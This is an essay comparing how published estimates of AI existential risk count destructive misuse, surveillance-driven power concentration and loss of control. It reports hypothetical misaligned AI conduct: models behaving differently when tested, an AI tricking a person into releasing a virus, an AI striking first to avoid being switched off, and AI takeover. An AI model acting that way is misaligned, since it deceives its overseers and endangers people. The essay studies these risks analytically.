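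Capable defenders can make these wars more or less likely. Martin doubts that any country will gain a military lead equivalent to more than a century, which is roughly what his 2084 scenario requires. Equal rivals make that kind of conquest unlikely, but they also have the second arsenal required for a ruinous war. If a bid for control has a 10 per cent chance of ending in such a war when rivals are weak and a 30 per cent chance when they are strong, strong rivals reduce the number of ruinous wars only if they deter more than two-thirds of bids. Even if they deterred fewer, they might still be worth having, because they would prevent many successful conquests.

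The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that automating military command might make some decisions more precise and considered but also speed up escalation. Agreements that give leaders time to check whether an alarm is real would address that danger more directly than better weapons on either side.

### An AI that destroys without seeking power

People who expect misaligned AI to seek domination usually argue that power helps a model achieve whatever goal it has, so training on many different tasks may teach it to seek power and eventually to take the world from humans. Amodei disputes the assumption that a model will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more complicated, with many humanlike motives and personalities learned from human writing.

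He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because some of those personalities could be destructive. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel against humanity. It might decide that people deserve extermination for eating animals, or that it is in a video game it can win only by eliminating every other player. It might also develop a personality that people would call paranoid or violent in a human. "None of these are power-seeking, exactly", he writes, but each could lead a very capable system to kill everyone.

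If an AI tried to kill everyone without any user asking it to, that would be misalignment, not misuse. Yet the outcome would have more in common with a cult's pandemic than with an AI ruling over living people. Ngo's comparison between a rogue AI and a concentration of power therefore fits only some rogue AIs. Destruction and control can still overlap, because an AI that wanted everyone dead might first have to gain control of weapons and factories, but it would want that control only until it had killed everyone.

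An AI that seeks resources might accept a share of them in return for peace, but one that seeks human extinction has no reason to settle. The second kind may also be careless about its own survival, which makes it harder to deter but perhaps easier to catch. Amodei expects destructive behaviour to threaten individual people before it can threaten humanity, so developers might get warnings. They could still miss these, because models sometimes behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

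Defenders with their own AI systems can help if those systems don't share the same flaw. If most of the world's institutions ran copies of one model, a flaw in its personality could turn many of the defenders' systems against them at once. The number of computers each side owned beforehand would then be a poor guide to who was safe.

### Prevention that concentrates power

Measures to prevent destruction can create the means of domination. Bostrom's case for drastic prevention begins with the "semi-anarchic default condition", his term for the world as it is. In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. The population also includes an "apocalyptic residual", people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost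 to themselves.

He considers milder remedies and finds none that works in general. Stopping all technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. Censorship fails once someone else rediscovers the secret, and punishment can't deter everyone. To be safe from a Type-1 vulnerability, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing mass destruction.

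Every state would have to do it, because if a single attack could kill billions, one country that refused, even to protect a constitutional right to privacy, would endanger all the others. So he argues that the world would also need a global authority able to compel states to act. The same authority could remove the danger of a first strike that is safe for the attacker by banning the weapons and sending inspectors.

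Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. He calculates that the whole system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the tags cost about $140 per person a year. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used.

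He also doesn't think governments can safely wait until a threat appears. They might have only hours or days to act once someone publishes a scientific paper and a blog post explaining how to misuse it, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

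The danger is greater at the global level. Surveillance could protect a despotic government from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival country left to show a better alternative. Bostrom also says that one superpower dominant enough to impose order in an emergency would, in theory, be enough just to prevent devastation. Such a superpower would have something very close to a decisive strategic advantage, so the dominance that let it prevent devastation would also make power-seizing misuse possible.

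Critics doubt that anyone could keep such a system within its original purpose. Bostrom quotes a 2013 warning by Julian Sanchez, who writes about privacy and surveillance. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities, for many years, scrupulously used only with a warrant. The cameras would still be hard to remove, and a later government could misuse them out of panic, malice or overconfidence in its own judgement.

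Martin tells a similar story about a future alliance of democracies. Its members respond to terrorist attacks that use AI by adopting a "temporary" surveillance state, which spreads into other areas of life and becomes permanent. He gives the full story a plausibility of only 3, because courts, interest groups and public opinion would resist, but he thinks weaker versions are much more likely. In another scenario, a company secretly builds an obedient superintelligence, fears that a less careful rival will soon do the same, and takes over the world to prevent a disaster. He calls it extremely foolish to rely on the good intentions of a group in that position.

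Hanson's objection to basing policy on extreme scenarios applies here too. Surveillance might not even reduce destruction overall. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its people, so stronger control at home could make war between states worse.

Bostrom has several replies. Designers could divide access to the system so that independent parties must all agree before anyone uses it, and each official sees only what he needs. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. And even if surveillance did make totalitarianism more likely, the protection might be worth that risk. The first reply needs institutions that stay independent for as long as the system exists, and a would-be dictator would attack that independence. Bostrom says more study is needed to tell whether such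 a design would work in practice, and he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks overall.

A surveillance system that prevents most catastrophic attacks can still increase existential risk if it makes permanent dictatorship more likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century of an attack that causes a global catastrophe, and that humanity would fail to recover from one such attack in twenty. The existential risk is then 0.5 per cent. A system that prevented nine attacks in ten would reduce this to 0.05 per cent, but if it also created a 1 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship, the total would be about 1.05 per cent. Far fewer people would be likely to die, but humanity's long-term future would be in more danger. If humanity would instead fail to recover from half of such attacks, the same system would cut existential risk from 5 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

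Reducing the risk of destruction can raise the risk of lasting control, and vice versa. Giving everyone powerful AI makes it harder for one ruler to dominate, but it also gives more people the means to destroy. Martin acknowledges that measures against terrorists and measures against excessive surveillance can seem to contradict each other. The conflict isn't inevitable, though. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower steps, including screening laboratory staff, having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, and improving air filtration. Air filters protect everyone in a building without giving anyone power over them, whereas screening gives the authorities some power over a small number of people.

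## How estimates of AI risk count destructive misuse

Anyone choosing between preventing destruction and preventing lasting control would want to know how likely each is. Published estimates of AI risk are of limited help because most combine several dangers in one figure and some cover only one.

Suppose a cult uses an obedient AI to start a pandemic, and humanity never recovers. Some estimates of AI risk exclude this event because they count only catastrophes caused by AI systems that escape human control. Others give a total for AI that may or may not include it. A few give a separate figure for misuse or war, though that figure may also cover a would-be dictator's use of AI.

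### Estimates limited to loss of control

One of the most detailed estimates of existential risk from AI deliberately excludes destructive misuse by a cult. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) set out six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

| Claim | Probability |
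|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65 per cent |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80 per cent |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive | 40 per cent |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 per cent |
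| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40 per cent |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

The cult's pandemic doesn't fit the fourth claim, because an AI that helps a cult at the cult's request is not seeking power in an unintended way. A pandemic would count only if a misaligned AI caused it as part of a bid for power, possibly by using a person to carry it out. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. That might kill as many people as the cult's attack, but it would count as misalignment because the AI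 would have tricked the person who released the virus.

Carlsmith also leaves out misaligned systems that destroy without seeking power, such as Amodei's imagined AI that thinks it is in a video game. He acknowledges these limits, calling his subject "a very specific type of worry". Quoting his 5 or 10 per cent as the whole risk from AI treats every other danger as zero, which he did not do.

A survey question can have the same limit. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the research group's October 2023 poll of 2,778 AI researchers. Some of them estimated the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 10 per cent. That figure shouldn't include the cult's pandemic either, because the cult controls its AI.

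Paul Christiano's latest public warning, from September 2026, also concerns control. He described a "meaningful risk" that people will soon lose control of AI, with disastrous, irreversible results, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The warning includes no number, so it doesn't update the detailed breakdown he published in 2023, which did include terrorism.

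### Totals for everything AI might cause

AI Impacts also asked a broader question, with no deadline, about how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports.

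The cult's pandemic counts toward this total if it kills everyone. If a few people survive but never rebuild, respondents have to decide whether the survivors are "disempowered". A human dictator is harder to classify, because some respondents might say that humanity still holds power when one human rules.

Subtracting the median answer to the narrow question from the median answer to the broad one doesn't give an estimate of misuse risk. The narrow question has the higher median, so the difference is minus 5 percentage points. No one could consistently think loss of control more likely to end in extinction or disempowerment than AI of every kind, which includes loss of control. But different people answered the two questions, and many may have been choosing between round numbers such as 5 and 10. AI Impacts got the same odd result in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which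 it ran between June and August of that year.

The same survey separated the two kinds of misuse only when it asked how much concern various scenarios deserve. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues report that 73 per cent of respondents thought AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted substantial or extreme concern. The same percentage said so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

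These percentages measure how many people are worried, so 73 per cent doesn't mean that either event has a 73 per cent chance of happening. Someone can be extremely concerned about a disaster that they think has a 1 per cent chance. The scenarios also have no minimum death toll and don't have to be permanent. A ruler who used AI to watch his own citizens for ten years would fit the description, and so would a group whose virus killed a hundred people.

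A newer poll also cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe, but it suggests that misuse is a common worry among researchers. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and most of them saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

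Estimates can depend as much on who answers as on what the question covers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. These people had chosen to attend, however, and their question was worded slightly differently. An older survey of 550 people, from 2012 to 2014, found a smaller gap between groups. The blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, compared with around 7 per cent among technical researchers.

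### Forecasters who discussed their reasons

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the sources of their disagreement. Over that time, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

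This study's definition of catastrophe covers destruction more fully than domination. Josh Rosenberg, who co-wrote the study, explains in a comment collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team first wanted a definition closer to Ord's but struggled to write clear rules for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had happened. They settled on extinction or a lasting collapse of civilization. The cult's pandemic therefore qualifies if AI counts as its cause, but a permanent dictatorship over a large and prosperous population does not. Carlsmith's estimate, by contrast, includes a rich world ruled by AI systems and excludes the pandemic.

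The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the definition also misses many AI takeovers. He expects the economy to grow enormously after a typical takeover, and he expects whoever is in power to keep some humans alive. As a check on its results, the institute had also asked how likely it was that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32 per cent among concerned participants and 1 per cent among sceptics.

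Those answers suggest that the two groups also disagree about recovery. The concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe is more than half its median for mass death on this scale, while the sceptics' is only about an eighth. The comparison is rough because the medians come from separate questions, but it fits one of the groups' main disagreements, which was whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

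The study didn't divide its totals by cause. Each group looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change its mind. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Destructive misuse may therefore make up a larger share of the sceptics' very small total than of the concerned group's large one.

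When the participants considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harm, including very low well-being, their median estimates were much closer, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. A long and miserable dictatorship could count as such harm, so the broader question covers some outcomes that the first one excluded.

### The 2026 panel

The institute has since published figures from a larger group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked AI experts and superforecasters about a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

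According to Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article, the median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 per cent. These figures don't directly replace the 2023 answers, because they are for a global catastrophe, not an existential one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports separate forecasts for slower and faster AI progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert's figure for 2100 is 2 per cent. If by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figure is 10 per cent. Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a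 tenth of humanity.

Respondents named several routes to catastrophe, including engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI escalates, and a rogue AI. One respondent thought the most plausible routes would involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. So at least some of the panel had destructive misuse in mind. But the institute describes the event as "directly caused by AI", so a strict reader might not count a pandemic that a cult caused with AI's help.

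Others on the panel interpreted the connection to AI very loosely. Those who attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. By that reasoning, almost any engineered pandemic later this century would count as an AI catastrophe, even if the attackers had used AI only to translate a few papers.

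Older forecasts used a different test. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes questions on the prediction site Metaculus about a fall of at least 10 per cent in the human population within five years. The questions define an AI catastrophe as one "resulting principally from" the deployment of AI. The cult's pandemic could easily fail this test. If the members already had most of the skills and AI corrected two serious mistakes, the pandemic might not have happened without AI, but few people would say it resulted principally from AI.

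LEAP also asked about political power, though not about permanent control. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a disaster for the people who live there, but those governments would not control other countries, and they could fall. The two questions separate destruction from political control, but their thresholds and dates are too different for a direct comparison.

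The panel mentioned deliberate misuse in its explanations of smaller disasters but gave no figure for it. The median expert thought there was a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and less often transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. That ranking may not hold for larger death tolls, since a transport accident can kill 50 people but not 800 million.

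### Warnings from individual researchers

In September 2026 several well-known researchers gave much higher figures. After the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, and wrote that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes such warnings mainly to fears of an unintended loss of control, but Hubinger's figure doesn't distinguish between an AI serving its own aims and one serving a person's.

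Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that AI will be able to design "very nasty viruses", and that there are countless other ways it could get rid of humanity "if it wanted to". The last phrase suggests he was thinking of an AI with hostile aims of its own. If so, his estimate includes an engineered pandemic only when the AI decides to start it.

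*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a statement in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. It also mentions a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is conditional and not a forecast of what will happen, because he may think regulation or a slowdown likely.

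All four figures are for extinction, so they exclude a dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive. Any misuse they include is the destructive kind. But none of the four researchers divided his figure among misalignment, terrorism and war, so two people who both say 10 per cent could disagree completely about the cause. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained to Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A forecast of extinction is hard to test in advance, and harder still when the forecaster hasn't said how it would happen.

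### Estimates that name misuse or war

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the clearest attempt to estimate misuse separately. The survey was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and estimated the probability that each of several scenarios had caused it.

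Three scenarios concerned misaligned AI. In the first, a single hostile system quickly became capable of dominating the world. In the second, many systems learned to seek influence and then failed catastrophically. In the third, AI pursued easily measured goals instead of the ones people cared about, and humanity gradually lost some of its influence over the future.

The other two named scenarios centred on deliberate human action. The war scenario was "some kind of war between humans, exacerbated by developments in AI", in which people's deliberate actions were the immediate cause of the catastrophe. The misuse scenario was "Intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors", excluding wars that would not have happened without developments in AI. There was also an option for any other scenario.

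Each of the five named scenarios had a median between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "other scenarios" had 20 per cent. Misuse and war therefore each seemed about as likely as any one kind of misalignment. But medians can't be added like ordinary shares. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios sum to at most 37.5 per cent, yet respondents' median for the three combined was 50 per cent. Adding the medians for misuse and war could be just as misleading.

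The cult's pandemic clearly belongs under misuse. If a government released the same disease in a war that AI had helped to start, it would belong under war. If a misaligned AI released it, it would belong under one of the first two misalignment scenarios. But the misuse scenario also covers a ruler who uses obedient AI to establish a permanent tyranny, and respondents gave one figure for both the ruler and the cult. Someone who answered 10 per cent might have been thinking almost entirely of the ruler or almost entirely of the cult.

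*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, as posted on LessWrong, also defined "due to AI" very broadly, to cover any existential catastrophe that different choices about AI would have avoided. One reader pointed out that a nuclear war in 2050 could qualify even if nobody had built advanced AI, because a well-aligned system might have prevented it. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear to respondents. By the same rule, a pandemic that terrorists caused without any AI could count as due to AI if better use of AI would have stopped it.

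Clarke and his colleagues were cautious about their results. They asked people to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, and the median respondent still rated their confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. The survey is also more than six years old and predates ChatGPT and every laboratory trial of AI assistance, so it is better evidence that specialists disagreed in 2020 than of how likely misuse is now.

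Samuel Martin later used the survey to build his own list of misuse disasters, sorted by outcome. He separates totalitarianism, in which a bad value system gains absolute control, from war and from decay, in which AI makes civilization more fragile. This is close to the distinction between control and destruction, but he gives plausibility scores rather than probabilities.

### Christiano's three kinds of failure

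Christiano's breakdown of 2023 comes nearest to giving destruction a probability of its own. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22 per cent. This consisted of 15 per cent for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 per cent for takeover by the even smarter systems that those might build in turn. He then considered whether humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. His total was 46 per cent, the sum of three parts:

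- 22 per cent for AI takeover, with most humans dying in about half of these cases
- 9 per cent for most humans dying for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism
- 15 per cent for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people "driving ourselves crazy"

The cult's pandemic falls in the 9 per cent and a human dictatorship in the 15 per cent, so the split separates the two outcomes of misuse, which the survey's did not. But neither figure covers misuse alone. The 9 per cent can also include accidents and wars in which AI plays little part, because Christiano counted deaths during the period of rapid change after powerful AI arrives. He said he wouldn't describe such deaths as "from AI" if another technology caused them.

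The 9 per cent may also be too high as an estimate of permanent loss. Christiano defined "most humans" as more than half, then used the same 9 per cent for extinction. When a reader asked about this, he said he had been imprecise, and that he thought the two probabilities were close but wasn't sure. Luisa Rodriguez's work on recovery suggests they could be far apart, because she judged extinction exceedingly unlikely after half of humanity died. If only a tenth of these catastrophes caused permanent loss, the 9 per cent would become 0.9 per cent.

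He warned readers not to rely on any of these estimates. Only the 15 per cent for takeover by systems that humans build was closely related to his work, and he said his answer might be 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 per cent another. The breakdown is most useful as a way to arrange the possibilities, to which other people can assign their own probabilities.

One reader did something similar in reply, putting the chance that misuse would cause an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent, mainly because AI will be very good at making weapons. The reader thought takeover was more likely, and gave a 33 per cent chance that events would fit none of the categories. The resulting total for doom was 31 per cent, and misuse seems to account for about 7 percentage points of that. The emphasis on weapons suggests destructive misuse, but weapons can also help someone conquer the world.

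### Separating recovery from control

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a set of recommendations to Open Philanthropy, instead gives separate figures for catastrophes in which people lose control of AI and those in which they don't. It then separates recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones.

| | People lose control of AI | People keep control of AI | Total |
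|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity can't recover | 5.7 per cent | 6.0 per cent | 11.7 per cent |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3 per cent | 10.9 per cent | 14.3 per cent |

The 6.0 per cent includes the cult's pandemic. The recommendations single out engineered pandemics and nuclear war as the dangers to guard against in the second column, so destruction appears to be a large concern there. But "people keep control of AI" covers the dictator as well as the cult, and the table doesn't separate cases by who ends up in power.

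These figures imply that about 35 per cent of the catastrophes in which people keep control of their AI would be permanent. Rodriguez's arguments about survivors suggest that this share is too high for pandemics and ordinary nuclear wars. The share is easier to defend if it includes dictatorships or attacks that leave almost nobody alive.

A larger and more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rates destructive weapons and concentrated power separately. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds. The five risks they expected to do the most severe harm in the next five years included both "weapons & cyberattacks", which covers biological and nuclear weapons, and "power centralization".

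The experts also judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. LEAP's median expert gave 0.3 per cent for almost the same period, but most of the difference could come from the threshold. The Delphi study gave a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as examples of a catastrophe, while LEAP required more than 800 million deaths. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify for the Delphi study on financial losses alone. The Delphi ratings are good evidence that experts take both kinds of misuse seriously, but not of how much either contributes to existential risk.

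The table below lists the estimates made since 2020. "The cult" is the group that uses obedient AI to start a pandemic from which humanity never recovers.

| Estimate | Date and sample | Period | Figure | Where the cult falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021, revised 2022; one researcher | By 2070 | About 5 per cent, later above 10 | Left out |
| AI Impacts, question on control | October 2023; part of a sample of 2,778 | No deadline | Median 10 per cent | Left out |
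| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, broad question | October 2023; 1,321 researchers | No deadline | Median 5 per cent, mean 16.2 | In the total |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Published 2026; audience at Harvard | No deadline | Median between 40 and 60 per cent | In the total |
| Forecasting Research Institute, concerned and sceptical groups | April–May 2023; 22 people | By 2100 | 20 and 0.12 per cent | In the total, if AI counts as the cause |
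| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | May–June 2026; expert panel | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.3, 2 and 5 per cent, for the death of over a tenth of humanity | In the total, if AI counts as the direct cause |
| Hubinger, in the L.A. Times | September 2026; one researcher | Ten years | Above 10 per cent, for extinction | Unclear |
| Hinton, in International Business Times | September 2026; one researcher | Ten years | 10 per cent, for extinction | Unclear, probably left out |
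| Irving, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* | Cited in 2026; one researcher | No date given | About 50 per cent, for extinction | Unclear |
| Williams, in the same work | September 2026; one researcher | Three years | 70 per cent without regulation or a slowdown | Unclear |
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020; 75 researchers | Assumes an AI catastrophe has happened | Medians of 10 to 12.5 per cent each for misuse and war | Misuse, together with dictators |
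| Christiano | 2023; one researcher | Ten years after powerful AI | 22 per cent takeover, 9 other mass death, 15 other failures | In the 9 per cent |
| A reader's reply to Christiano | 2023; one person | No date given | 10 per cent for misuse, before allowing for unforeseen outcomes | Misuse |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | Joint estimate by its authors | No date in the summary table | 6.0 per cent permanent, 10.9 recoverable, with AI under control | In the 6.0 per cent |
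| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025; 272 experts | 2025–2030 | Above 10 per cent for 18 of 24 risks, at a much lower threshold | Weapons and cyberattacks, apart from concentrated power |

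## How estimates of pandemic risk count the part played by AI

If a cult used AI to start a pandemic, the attack would belong equally in an estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics and an estimate of the risk from AI. Most estimates of pandemic risk don't mention AI, but they cover attacks that AI made possible, so they may include part of the risk of destructive AI misuse.

### Ord's two figures

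In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. His figures for particular causes include 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics.

The cult's pandemic counts as an engineered pandemic because the AI follows the cult's orders, but the same disease would count as a risk from unaligned AI if a hostile AI released it.

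Ord's 1 in 30 also covers attacks without AI, weapons that states release and accidents in laboratories, and he doesn't say how much each contributes. Someone who expects AI to guide nearly all biological work within a few decades could attribute most of the 1 in 30 to pandemics in which AI played a part, while someone who thinks laboratory skill will remain the main obstacle would attribute much less. Either way, people who quote the 1 in 10 as Ord's estimate of the danger from AI leave out whatever AI adds to the danger from disease.

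A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also has no figure for AI and pandemics together. It put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent from superintelligent AI and about 2 per cent from pandemics.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, disease, nuclear weapons and other dangers. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that the two groups hardly converged after months of debate, and that they disagreed most about AI.

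Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay the people who were right. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will say. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

The tournament used the usual thresholds, counting the death of 10 per cent of humanity as a catastrophe and fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published its results on AI in a post. The figures are medians, and the experts are the roughly 30 AI specialists who answered.

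| Caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01 per cent | 0.73 per cent | 2.13 per cent |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35 per cent | 5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 0.38 per cent |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 3 per cent |

Superforecasters on the institute's 2026 panel gave a similar figure, a 2.4 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, but the panel's experts gave only 5 per cent. The choice of experts may explain much of the difference from the experts' figure in the 2022 tournament, which recruited partly through organizations that work on existential risk. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where such risks are a common concern, compared with 9 per cent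 of its superforecasters.

The results for disease come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post Williams wrote with the institute. Here the experts are specialists in biological risk, and all the figures are for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, biorisk experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent |
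| Natural pathogens | 1 per cent | 0.85 per cent | 0.0018 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

Adding the risks from the two kinds of pathogen gives an extinction risk of about 1 per cent for the experts and 0.012 per cent for the superforecasters. Engineered pathogens account for nearly all of the experts' figure and most of the superforecasters'. The experts' figure is about a third of Ord's 1 in 30, but his estimate runs to 2120 and includes a collapse that leaves many people alive.

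The experts' median estimate of 1 per cent is a weak basis for any conclusion. Fourteen biorisk experts entered the tournament, but only seven completed the final survey, so the median is one person's answer. Eight of the original fourteen were graduate students. Williams warns against treating these experts as representative of the field, and thinks they probably worry more about catastrophe than most people who work on health security.

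Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to kill almost everyone. For engineered pathogens, the ratio is 1 in 3 for the experts and 1 in 80 for the superforecasters. For AI, it is 1 in 4 for the experts and about 1 in 6 for the superforecasters. These ratios are inexact because they compare separate medians, but the superforecasters' two figures are far enough apart to show that they thought a catastrophe caused by AI was much more likely to kill almost everyone than one caused by an engineered pathogen.

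Their reasons for the AI forecasts help to explain this. Some teams argued that an AI might improve itself until it had new means of killing, or might attack first so that nobody could switch it off. A disease can do neither, so the two groups disagreed far more about whether an engineered pandemic would cause extinction (their medians differ by a factor of 100) than about whether it would kill a tenth of humanity (a factor of less than four).

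The forecasters' record over three years gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate, the 1 per cent or the 0.01 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with events on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that forecasters' accuracy on these questions was unrelated to their beliefs about existential risk.

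### What the forecasters had in mind

The institute feared that a detailed discussion of how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity could inspire an attack, so it kept questions about such pathogens out of the main tournament. It asked for numbers without explanations, so nobody can check how many of the seven experts were thinking of AI.

The main tournament did ask about a less severe outcome, in which an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. The biorisk experts gave it a 10.25 per cent chance and the superforecasters 4 per cent. Most teams expected technology to make pathogens easier to produce or alter, so that more people could make a dangerous one. Several forecasters also thought attack would be easier than defence.

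This description would fit both a chatbot that advised a beginner and cheaper laboratory equipment, and the summary of the arguments doesn't distinguish between them. Forecasters also stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They may have expected AI to help attackers at some point in the century, but they had seen little of the kind of AI that now worries Amodei.

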